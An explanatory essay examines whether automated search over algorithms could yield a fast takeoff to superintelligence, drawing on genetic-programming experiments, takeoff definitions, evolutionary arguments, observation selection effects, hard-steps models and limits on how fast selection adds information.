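# Whether search over algorithms could yield rapid progress toward superintelligence

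## What is a search over algorithms, and what would a fast takeoff by that route be?

Algorithm search is an automated process that generates candidate algorithms, scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. An algorithm is any definite procedure that a computer can run, from a routine that sorts a list to the rule by which a neural network learns. Computer scientists have run such searches on small problems for decades. The idea attracts wider interest because natural selection produced human intelligence by varying and filtering nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, without a designer. Some writers infer that a computer could repeat the process much faster and continue past the human level to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

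Alan Turing (1950) proposed a search over algorithms. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write by hand a program that could pass for a human in conversation, and he wanted a faster method. He proposed programming a child's mind instead, educating it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped that this process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described the feedback that could produce a fast takeoff. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent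 Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument applies to any design method at which the machine beats people, whether or not the method involves search.

### Evolving a program that sorts

Every algorithm search repeats a loop. A rule called the variation operator makes a batch of new candidate programs from old ones. An evaluator, which may be a program, a test or a person, gives each candidate a score, called the fitness signal. The search keeps the best candidates and uses them to make the next batch.

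Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, built a very small version that evolves programs to sort a list of numbers. Each generation has 20 programs, and those in the first are random. The evaluator runs each program on three shuffled lists, of 10, 30 and 50 numbers, and measures how far every number is from its proper place. A sorted list scores 1 and a reversed list scores −1. The four programs with the highest average scores become parents. To make children, the system cuts two parents at the same line, swaps the pieces, and sometimes replaces a statement with a random one. The search continues until a program works.

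Listing every possible program and testing each one works for the tiniest sorting problems, but it quickly becomes infeasible as they grow. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Four numbers make six pairs, and the smallest network that sorts them has five comparisons, as *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) notes. The search space, which is the set of all candidates the search could generate, therefore contains 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences, which a laptop can test in well under a second. Nine numbers make 36 pairs, and *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014) proved that the smallest network has 25 comparisons. That gives 36²⁵, or about 8 × 10³⁸, sequences. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take nearly two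 trillion times the age of the universe.

The search is hard because there are too many candidates, not because each one takes long to test. A network that correctly sorts every string of zeros and ones will sort anything, so 512 inputs are enough to test a network for nine numbers, instead of all 362,880 orderings. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) relies on this principle. The 2014 proof reduces the number of candidates by finding a small set of opening sequences that can stand in for all the others, which is already a kind of guidance.

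Programs with loops and jumps make a larger space still. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, Rosin (2018) searched programs written in a simplified form of the machine language of ordinary processors. Each program has 32 instructions, and each instruction pairs one of 14 operations with one of 16 operands (what the operation acts on). That makes 224 possibilities per instruction and 224³², or about 10⁷⁵, programs. The search makes small changes, mostly to one or two instructions at a time, and awards a point for every number that ends up in the right place, so a partly working program outscores a useless one. It found a slow sorting program in 60 of 100 attempts of at most 18 million candidates each. Fast sorting was much harder, with one attempt in 30 succeeding at up to a billion candidates per attempt, and only after Rosin relaxed the time limit on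 the longest test lists. The successful program was comb sort, which humans had published decades before.

Even a billion is a tiny fraction of 10⁷⁵, so the search clearly depends heavily on partial credit. Rosin also tried exhaustive search on his smallest task, which was to find the last zero in a list. It needed about 400 million tries, more than a thousand times as many as the guided search.

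The search is easier than the size of the space suggests, because a great many different programs sort. The difficulty depends on what fraction of programs do. Stimpson measured this fraction in three programming languages by generating random programs and counting how many worked without modification. The table compares the median number of programs that his evolving populations went through (generations times 20) with the number that blind sampling would need for an even chance of one success. The calculations use his fractions and generation counts for programs with two variables.

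| Language | Share of random programs that sort | Blind sampling | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made loop and compare-and-swap | 1 in 760 | 530 | 4,800 |
| Compare-and-swap, but loops built from jumps | 1 in 390,000 | 270,000 | 600,000 |
| Comparing and swapping also separate | 1 in 31 million | 21 million | 700,000 |

Blind sampling takes less computation in the first two languages, but evolution takes about a thirtieth as much in the last. When Stimpson varied only the number of variables, the number of generations evolution needed grew roughly as one over the square root of the share of working programs. The computation needed for blind sampling grows in direct proportion to their rarity. So if working programs become a hundred times rarer, blind sampling needs a hundred times more computation and evolution perhaps ten times more. This relationship is approximate, comes from very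 small systems, and broke down when he varied program length instead. Even if it held at every scale, some problems would still be infeasible for evolution. If one program in 10⁶⁰ worked, evolution would need something like 10³⁰ generations.

A bad fitness signal can also remove evolution's advantage. Evolution did worse in Stimpson's middle language than the square-root pattern in the other two would suggest. He suggests this may be because a single compare-and-swap slightly improves a list's order on average, so a mutation that inserts one can raise the score even while it breaks an almost finished loop. *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (2019) cites a similar result from a project on automatic software repair, in which random search beat genetic programming (the standard name for evolving programs) in 23 of 24 cases.

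The other place to add guidance is the variation operator. Random edits mostly produce broken code, but a language model trained on human programs proposes edits that are much more likely to run. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve takes this approach. In Stimpson's terms, the model raises the share of working programs among the candidates before selection.

### How algorithm search differs from training

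Most AI training today is gradient descent. An engineer first fixes the design of a neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and what each unit computes. The network has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error on some examples, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. The design and the rule for updating the weights stay the same throughout.

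Algorithm search changes a neural network's design or the rule used to train it. It might propose a new way to connect the layers or a new formula for adjusting the weights. There is usually no slope to follow from one proposal to the next, because two different programs have no halfway point between them as 0.3 and 0.4 do. The search therefore has to rely on each candidate's score.

The two processes often run one inside the other. The outer loop searches for an algorithm, and the inner algorithm it finds then performs the task. If the outer loop is looking for a better learning rule, each candidate rule has to be used to train a network before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Turing's scheme already has this structure, since the outer process chooses a child machine and the inner process is the child's education. Evolution has it too, because selection acted on genomes while individual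 animals learned within their lifetimes.

Nesting a training run inside each evaluation makes the search take much more compute. In his main experiments, Rosin could test billions of candidate programs in ten days on six desktop computers because each program ran only for a moment. When each candidate is a network that must be trained, the total compute is the number of candidates times the compute for one training run, so even a thousand candidates may be a lot. Researchers therefore rely on proxy evaluation, which replaces the full test with one that takes less compute, such as a small training run.

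The boundary between searching over algorithms and training a network is somewhat conventional, since a trained network is itself a procedure and gradient descent can be described as a search through the procedures that a given design can express. But the distinction matches a real division of labour in research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers by what the system improves. They put methods that update a model's own weights in one category (340 papers) and automated AI research, including the evolutionary discovery of programs, in another (139 papers). They observe that gains in automated research compound across systems, whereas a better set of weights improves one system. For example, a better learning rule can be used in every model trained afterwards.

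### What counts as a fast takeoff

"Takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, regardless of when human-level AI arrives. A search could run for a century before it found a human-level algorithm, and the takeoff after that could still take only a month.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known time spans for a takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He measures each takeoff from the point when a machine matches a typical adult with the usual books and tools to the point when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

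Later writers tend to use looser time limits. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. Under a common working definition, a takeoff is now fast if it takes about a year or less, which includes all of Bostrom's fast category and part of his moderate one.

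How strong an objection to a fast takeoff is can depend on how long the takeoff is supposed to last. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay in reply to Bostrom, calls it absurd that AI could go from below human level to far above it in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects take longer than that. This seems a strong objection to a takeoff in days or hours, at least for any step that involves training a large model. It is much weaker against a takeoff lasting a year, because AI developers already complete several rounds of design, training and testing in that time.

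The kind of superintelligence also matters. Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence (a mind like a human one, but much faster), collective superintelligence (a great many well-organised minds) and quality superintelligence (a mind that is better in kind, as human minds are compared with those of chimpanzees). If a search found a human-level algorithm that needed little computing power, extra hardware might produce the first two without further discoveries. Quality superintelligence would presumably require more searching or some other source of better designs.

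### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of this route tend to slide between three claims.

One claim is that a blind search could find human-level intelligence, given enough computation. This is close to trivial if computation is unlimited. If some program of finite length has human-level intelligence, a machine that lists programs in order of length and tests each one will eventually reach it, provided that the test can recognise it. The claim is interesting only if it includes an estimate of how much computation is enough. For that, its defenders need to estimate how rare such programs are or, failing that, how much computation evolution used (the evolution anchor), along with some reason to think that evolution's success was not a fluke. They also need an evaluator to test the programs. None of this is evidence about how fast progress would be after the search succeeded.

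A different claim is that search guided by capable models could speed up AI research. This claim is about productivity, which can be measured in principle, though the measurements so far are rough. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimate of the gain in the value of their work from AI tools was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and it suspects this is because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic and found that a survey of model use at the company gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

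A more direct estimate came in November 2026, in a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with writing code. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Salvaggio objects that such benchmarks cover only problems whose answers a machine can check, which may be a poor guide to the rest of research. The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of algorithm search, because help with code is much broader. Good evidence would compare the number of finished results from research with and without algorithm search, using equal computation.

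If the doubling is real and lasts, it would turn ten years of progress into five, which is a large effect but nowhere near a fast takeoff. Fitting ten years into one would take a sustained tenfold speed-up, and to support that, people bring in the remaining claim, that the search could improve itself and so accelerate. Establishing this would require a series of improvements, in which each improved version of the search finds the next improvement of similar size with less computation. A single case of a search improving part of its own machinery would not be enough. Hardware would also have to be held fixed, so that gains from bigger computers are not mistaken for gains from better searching.

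There is little public evidence of that kind. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all the papers they survey study bounded self-refinement. They add that outsiders can see work inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish, so the survey may be missing the most advanced attempts.

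## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that such a search can succeed?

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early proponent of the argument that evolution shows AI to be achievable. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, noted that evolution had produced intelligent animals on separate branches of the family tree despite limited time and materials, so he thought engineers could be confident of doing the same "in short order". He drew a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and aircraft far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. His revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), adds the premise the argument needs, that designing an equal to anything that evolved naturally is "not an impossibly difficult task", and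 replaces "in short order" with a time span similar to that of other technologies.

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that there will be human-level AI before long (within centuries), unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. The support for premise 2 is that people, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster.

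Chalmers lists several objections to premise 2, including that evolution might have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "intelligence" in both premises. Someone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck must then reject premise 1 instead. This makes the argument tidier but provides no evidence about how lucky evolution was.

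If the argument works, it shows that variation and selection can produce human-level intelligence from simple beginnings. It doesn't show how much computation that would take, and Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for a straightforward rerun of evolution is out of reach even after another century of Moore's law. It also doesn't show much about how soon a search could succeed, since people watched birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, raised a related objection within weeks of Moravec's essay, expressing doubt that the ideas then current in AI would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day.

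Evolution has not produced a superintelligence, so we have no natural example of one. Chalmers uses a separate premise for the step beyond human-level intelligence. He thinks that if artificial evolution produces a human-level system, people will probably be able to improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer. That seems reasonable, but it rests on experience with software, and biology does little to support it.

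### Why Earth is a biased sample

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) question whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that such a search could produce even human-level AI. The inference holds only if human intelligence was reasonably likely to evolve, and the fact that it evolved on Earth may be no evidence that it was.

Suppose the universe contains 10¹⁵ planets with life. In an easy world, intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, which makes 10¹⁴ civilisations. In a hard world, it evolves on one in 10¹², which makes 1,000. Now suppose someone starts out thinking these two worlds are equally likely, then learns that intelligence evolved on Earth.

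People are here to ask how easily intelligence evolves because it evolved on Earth. All 10¹⁴ civilisations in the easy world find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, and so do all 1,000 in the hard world. A civilisation makes this observation with probability 1 in either world, so on this reasoning the odds stay even. If an astronomer had instead picked Earth at random from all the planets with life and found a civilisation, this would be overwhelming evidence for the easy world. The chance of finding one would be 0.1 in the easy world and 10⁻¹² in the hard one, so the odds would go from even to 100 billion to one.

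This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom's own hard case is much more extreme: intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The visible universe is far too small to make even one success likely at those odds, so their case also requires a vastly larger or infinite universe, which some cosmological theories allow.

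The bias doesn't affect every evolved trait. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. Human existence doesn't depend on sonar, so if sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it. Finding it here is therefore evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

If Earth was an average planet with life, an algorithm search that did as much work as evolution did here would have a decent chance of success. If Earth was instead the one lucky planet in 10¹², the search might have to do about a trillion times as much work.

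### Two rules for reasoning about observers

The conclusion that the odds stay even relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the group of observers they count as relevantly like themselves. The main rival approach adds the self-indication assumption, under which observers should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers.

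Shulman and Bostrom compare self-sampling and self-indication with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Using self-sampling alone, a person who hasn't seen her room number thinks heads and tails equally likely. She then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain given heads but had a 1% chance given tails, so she now gives heads a probability of 100/101. If she also uses self-indication, she starts by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms then brings her back to even odds.

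In the planets example, the easy world has 10¹⁴ civilisations and the hard world 10³, so if civilisations are about equally populous, self-indication favours the easy world by 100 billion to one. The astronomer got the same answer by picking a planet at random. Self-indication in effect removes the selection effect and restores the evolutionary argument.

However, if intelligence evolved very easily, many civilisations would arise early in the lives of their planets and fewer would arise as late as ours. Widespread civilisations might also have colonised Earth before people evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-indication assumption, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but the probability that it is extremely hard to evolve is negligible.

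The main objection to this conclusion is that it depends so little on evidence. If biologists found evidence favouring the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone using self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis was false. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Self-indication can also turn a small suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, since simulated observers could be so numerous. Defenders can accept these implications, but they are large commitments to take on for an argument about AI.

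Self-sampling has a problem too, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, the woman in the thought experiment has no reason to move from even odds. In the planet case, adding animals like crows to the class would favour the easy world, because in the hard world hardly any members of the class would belong to a civilisation. Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there will probably be fewer people in future than we would otherwise expect. Many find that conclusion hard to believe, and philosophers have repeatedly proposed self-indication as a way to avoid it.

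Shulman and Bostrom don't settle the dispute. Luck is a minor worry for people who accept self-indication. People who don't accept it need evidence that the selection effect can't explain, and they can look for that evidence in two places in Earth's history.

### Intelligence in other animals

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved at least once, in our own ancestors. Impressive minds on other branches of the evolutionary tree are better evidence of what evolution does easily, because the selection effect gives no reason to expect them.

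The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after several failed attempts to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago, and one review rates them as comparable to the non-human great apes, citing their tool use, number sense and success at recognising themselves in mirrors.

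This makes it hard to believe that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities took astronomical luck, since several lineages evolved similar abilities. But nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The lineages' common ancestor might also have had some inconspicuous feature that made intelligence much easier to evolve later. Similarly, eyes with very different anatomy evolved in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

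It is also unclear whether these animals' brains could be developed much further. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by adding to it. Octopus intelligence might be similarly hard to extend, in which case how easily it evolved has little bearing on human-level AI.

Shulman is left with three possibilities, and animal behaviour does not distinguish between them. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm's nervous system. That worm may have been exceptionally lucky to have a type of brain that could be extended. Or there may be a very unlikely step between the intelligence of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses and that of humans.

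### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our own appearance that intelligence is rare. People appeared more than four billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. As *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, Carter assumed that the processes that set the pace of evolution are not directly related to those that set the lifetime of a star. It would then be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves early in Earth's habitable period. Carter therefore concluded that it typically takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, and that observers exist only on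 the rare planets where it evolved unusually quickly.

This counts against the evolutionary argument, but the same reasoning also limits how many improbable steps there were. In this model, a hard step is a necessary development expected to take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates the idea with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took noticeably less time than the others, but the three hard ones took about equally long, even though the hardest is a hundred times harder than the easiest of the three.

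The reason is fairly simple. Let T be the length of the habitable period, and suppose that n hard steps must happen in order. Once step i becomes possible, it has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time, and λᵢT is much less than 1. The probability density for the steps happening at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂−t₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ−tₙ₋₁)).

Each exponential is the chance that a step did not happen sooner. Since every λᵢT is tiny, every exponential is close to 1, and the whole expression is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which does not depend on the times. So among the planets where all n steps happen before T, every set of times is about equally likely, as if n darts had been thrown at random at a line of length T. The darts cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an average length of T/(n + 1).

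The difficulty of each step affects how many planets succeed, since the chance of success is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!, but it has almost no effect on when the steps happen on the planets that do. The steps are evenly spaced only on average, and Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, stresses that individual planets could depart from this pattern substantially.

Suppose Earth's habitable period began when the oceans formed, about 4.4 billion years ago, and will end 1.1 billion years from now, so that T is 5.5 billion years. With four hard steps, the average gap is 5.5/5 = 1.1 billion years, so the steps come on average after 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years. The last average time is today, which fits Earth very well.

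The last step tends to come later when there are more steps. Today is four-fifths of the way through the period, and the chance that all n darts land in the first four-fifths of the line is 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

A handful of hard steps is therefore plausible, but a hundred is not. Published estimates vary with their assumptions. Watson calculates that Carter's original habitable period of 10 billion years best fits a single step. Carter later favoured five or six steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Watson now suggests two or three, because some changes needed hundreds of millions of years to take effect. For example, microbes were producing oxygen long before it built up in the atmosphere.

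The mathematics has been partly tested outside astronomy. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out that the same model was introduced in 1953 to explain how cancer appears after several rare mutations. It is now standard in cancer research, and researchers have confirmed the pattern of timing it predicts. However, they can compare many cases of cancer but only one case of evolution on Earth.

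The timing of evolutionary transitions limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues show that Earth's history remains a reasonably likely observation even as the expected waiting times go to infinity. They conclude that the transitions to intelligent life probably take longer on average than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends quite heavily on their starting beliefs, which spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude up to a maximum that they admit is hard to choose without controversy. Our late arrival can also be explained without luck. Watson mentions a long chain of predictable innovations, or a planet that took billions of years to become suitable for complex life.

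The model also doesn't account for luck in steps that a planet may have only one chance to take. For example, the first type of nervous system to evolve might take over all the niches in which a better type could have appeared. Most planets might then be stuck with a type that can't lead to human-level intelligence, while the lucky ones would get there on an ordinary schedule. The timing of evolution on a lucky planet therefore wouldn't show how unlikely such a step was.

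Even if Carter is right that intelligence is rare, the hard steps in its evolution might not matter for AI. Watson's best candidates for these steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, less certainly, the origin of complex cells, neither of which an engineer with a working computer needs. The important question for algorithm search is how much luck was involved after nervous systems appeared.

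### The step from ape to human

Humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that the evolution of human intelligence has involved at most one hard step since then. If there were four hard steps and the last was very recent, the other three would have occurred at random times in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those three occurred in the final six million years is about 3 × 6/4,400, or 0.4%.

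However, a single extremely improbable step in evolution would be enough to defeat the argument. One hard step at the end fits the timing well, whether its odds were one in a million or one in 10¹⁰⁰. The timing also fits if the last hard step came much earlier.

The fact that no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence doesn't settle how hard it is to evolve. It would be strong evidence of difficulty if each lineage had developed undisturbed, but humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many species extinct, including, on Shulman and Bostrom's account, every other hominid. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where human-level intelligence evolves easily.

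Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat language as a possible hard step. Some linguists think human language depends on an operation that combines two items into one, which people can repeat to build sentences of any depth. If this ability required several mutations that were useless alone, selection could not have favoured them one at a time. Others think language evolved gradually under selection, as the eye did, which would not have required such a lucky combination of mutations.

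The forum essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* similarly proposes that a hard component of intelligence appeared by luck in a chimp-like ancestor, and that ordinary selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to use it. Rapid human progress after the split is therefore compatible with a lucky step just before it. The essay supports this with a loose analogy to problems that computers can't solve efficiently, and its author later called its treatment of observation selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". One reader replied that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds, which would suggest that any hard step came earlier.

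If there is a hard step between apes and humans, a blind search might reach a chimpanzee's abilities fairly reliably and then make no further progress for longer than the age of the Earth. A search that starts from human-written programs or text has an advantage, because these are products of the human mind. For the same reason, its success would not show that a blind search could have succeeded.

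## Where does the comparison with biological evolution hold, and where does it fail?

Biological evolution and algorithm search both work by repeated variation and selection, but most of the differences between them favour algorithm search. Some of these advantages shrink when each candidate is a mind that has to learn for months before anyone can judge it.

| Feature | Biological evolution | Algorithm search | Which it favours |
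|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, which shape the whole body | Programs, or whichever part of them the researcher picks | Artificial |
| How variants arise | Random copying errors and shuffling | Random edits, or a language model's edits | Artificial |
| What selection rewards | Surviving offspring | Any score a researcher can compute | Artificial, if the score is good |
| Generation time | About 25 years for humans | Milliseconds for tiny programs, months for large models | Artificial, for quick tests |
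| Population size | Every living member of the species | As many candidates as the computers can run | Natural, for large candidates |
| Recombination | Relatives' genomes line up, so children usually work | Swapping pieces usually breaks programs | Natural, for simple swaps |
| Memory of failures | None | A full record, if the researcher keeps one | Artificial |

Evolution had to keep whole animals alive, so a generation in which selection mostly acted on resistance to disease may have done little for intelligence. A researcher can vary only the learning rule and hold everything else fixed. But the researcher has to choose a search space that contains a good answer. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) gives an example from his own group. In the standard recurrent networks used for this kind of search, the connections stay fixed while the network runs, and only its activity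 changes. His group let the connections change too, and the new networks did better on some tasks that require a lot of memory. A search limited to standard networks would probably have missed this improvement.

Natural selection favors intelligence only when it leads to more surviving offspring, and a bigger brain needs more food. A researcher can reward problem-solving directly, but that reward may be useless early on. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. The scores would give no guidance until something about as clever as a human child had evolved. Natural selection favored small improvements much earlier, because a worm that found food slightly more often had more offspring.

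The artificial search's speed advantage also depends on how long each candidate takes to learn. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that an early human-like learning algorithm would need at least weeks or months, and quite possibly more than a year, to build up a common-sense picture of the world. At a year per generation, the search would run about 25 times faster than human evolution, not millions of times. It would also test far fewer candidates at once, because each would need a lot of hardware.

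Watkins notes in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual reproduction in nature tends to go with large genomes, small populations and long generations. A search over large AI systems has similar constraints, so recombination (mixing material from two parents) might be especially useful there. But two programs are generally not as closely matched as two members of a species, which have nearly the same genes in nearly the same order. Watkins adds that the benefits of sex require genetic codes that spread information across many genes, whereas a single wrong character can stop a program from running. A language model might get around this by reading two programs and writing a third that uses ideas from both.

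Evolution also keeps no record of what failed, so the same harmful mutation can arise repeatedly, and selection has to remove it each time. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* describes a principle known as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, harmful mutations must disappear as fast as they arise, and removing each one takes roughly one death, however slight the harm. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in a hundred million per generation, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. That makes about 30 errors in each copy of a human genome, though many of them are probably harmless. Yudkowsky concludes that most selection goes into preserving information the genome already has. Computers copy programs almost perfectly, so an algorithm search can use nearly all its selection for improvement.

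### How much information selection adds per generation

The usual limit on how much information natural selection can add to a species' genes in each generation comes from counting survivors. Suppose each couple has four children, and two survive to have children of their own. Selection has picked half of the children, which supplies as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question, or log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. If each couple has 16 children, the figure is log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. Robert Worden derived a limit of this kind, which applies to the whole species. A thousand couples don't gain a thousand bits, because selection acts on the same pool of genes in each family and mostly repeats the same results. On this basis, Yudkowsky puts the maximum for mammals at one bit per generation.

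The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome could hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. At one bit per generation and 25 years per generation, filling it would take 150 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Human evolution could take far less time because most of our ancestors bred much faster than people do. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) also points out that much of the sequence is to some degree random, so it probably contains far less information than the maximum.

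Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations. Under the limit of one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 240,000 bits since then. This is 30 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of plain text. If the limit is right, the inherited changes that turned an ape into a human contain very little information by the standards of modern software. They could still be extremely hard to find, since there are 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that many bits.

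In 1999 the physicist David MacKay got a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, each of G genes is either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 genes, half of them good on average, shuffling the parents' genes produces children whose totals have a standard deviation of about 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. If the better half of the children survive, the average survivor has about 40 more good genes than the average child. Shuffling then restores most of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. The gain is proportional to √G, so a hundred times as many genes allow ten times the gain. Without this shuffling, variation comes only from new mutations, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation.

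For a genome of 6 billion bits, √G is about 77,000, so the two limits differ enormously. But MacKay's model assumes that a good gene adds the same fitness whatever the other genes are. Real genes interact, so a child can inherit half of each of two gene combinations that each work only when complete. This makes 77,000 bits per generation look far too optimistic for any animal.

Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit, which covers populations with and without recombination. They first define a cost of selection,

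C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g,

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's expected number of offspring relative to the average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is ½ × 2 × log₂2 = 1 bit. The most information that selection can add in a generation is kNC, where N is the population size and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child, or 1 for asexual reproduction. A sexual population of 10,000 could therefore gain up to 20,000 bits.

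Real populations may gain much less than this, because they come close to the limit only when selection on each gene is weak, as it is when thousands of genes each have a small effect on a trait. When selection on a gene is as strong as possible, the gain falls to about one bit per unit of C, however large the population. Hledík and colleagues say that this is why earlier calculations, including Worden's, gave such strict limits.

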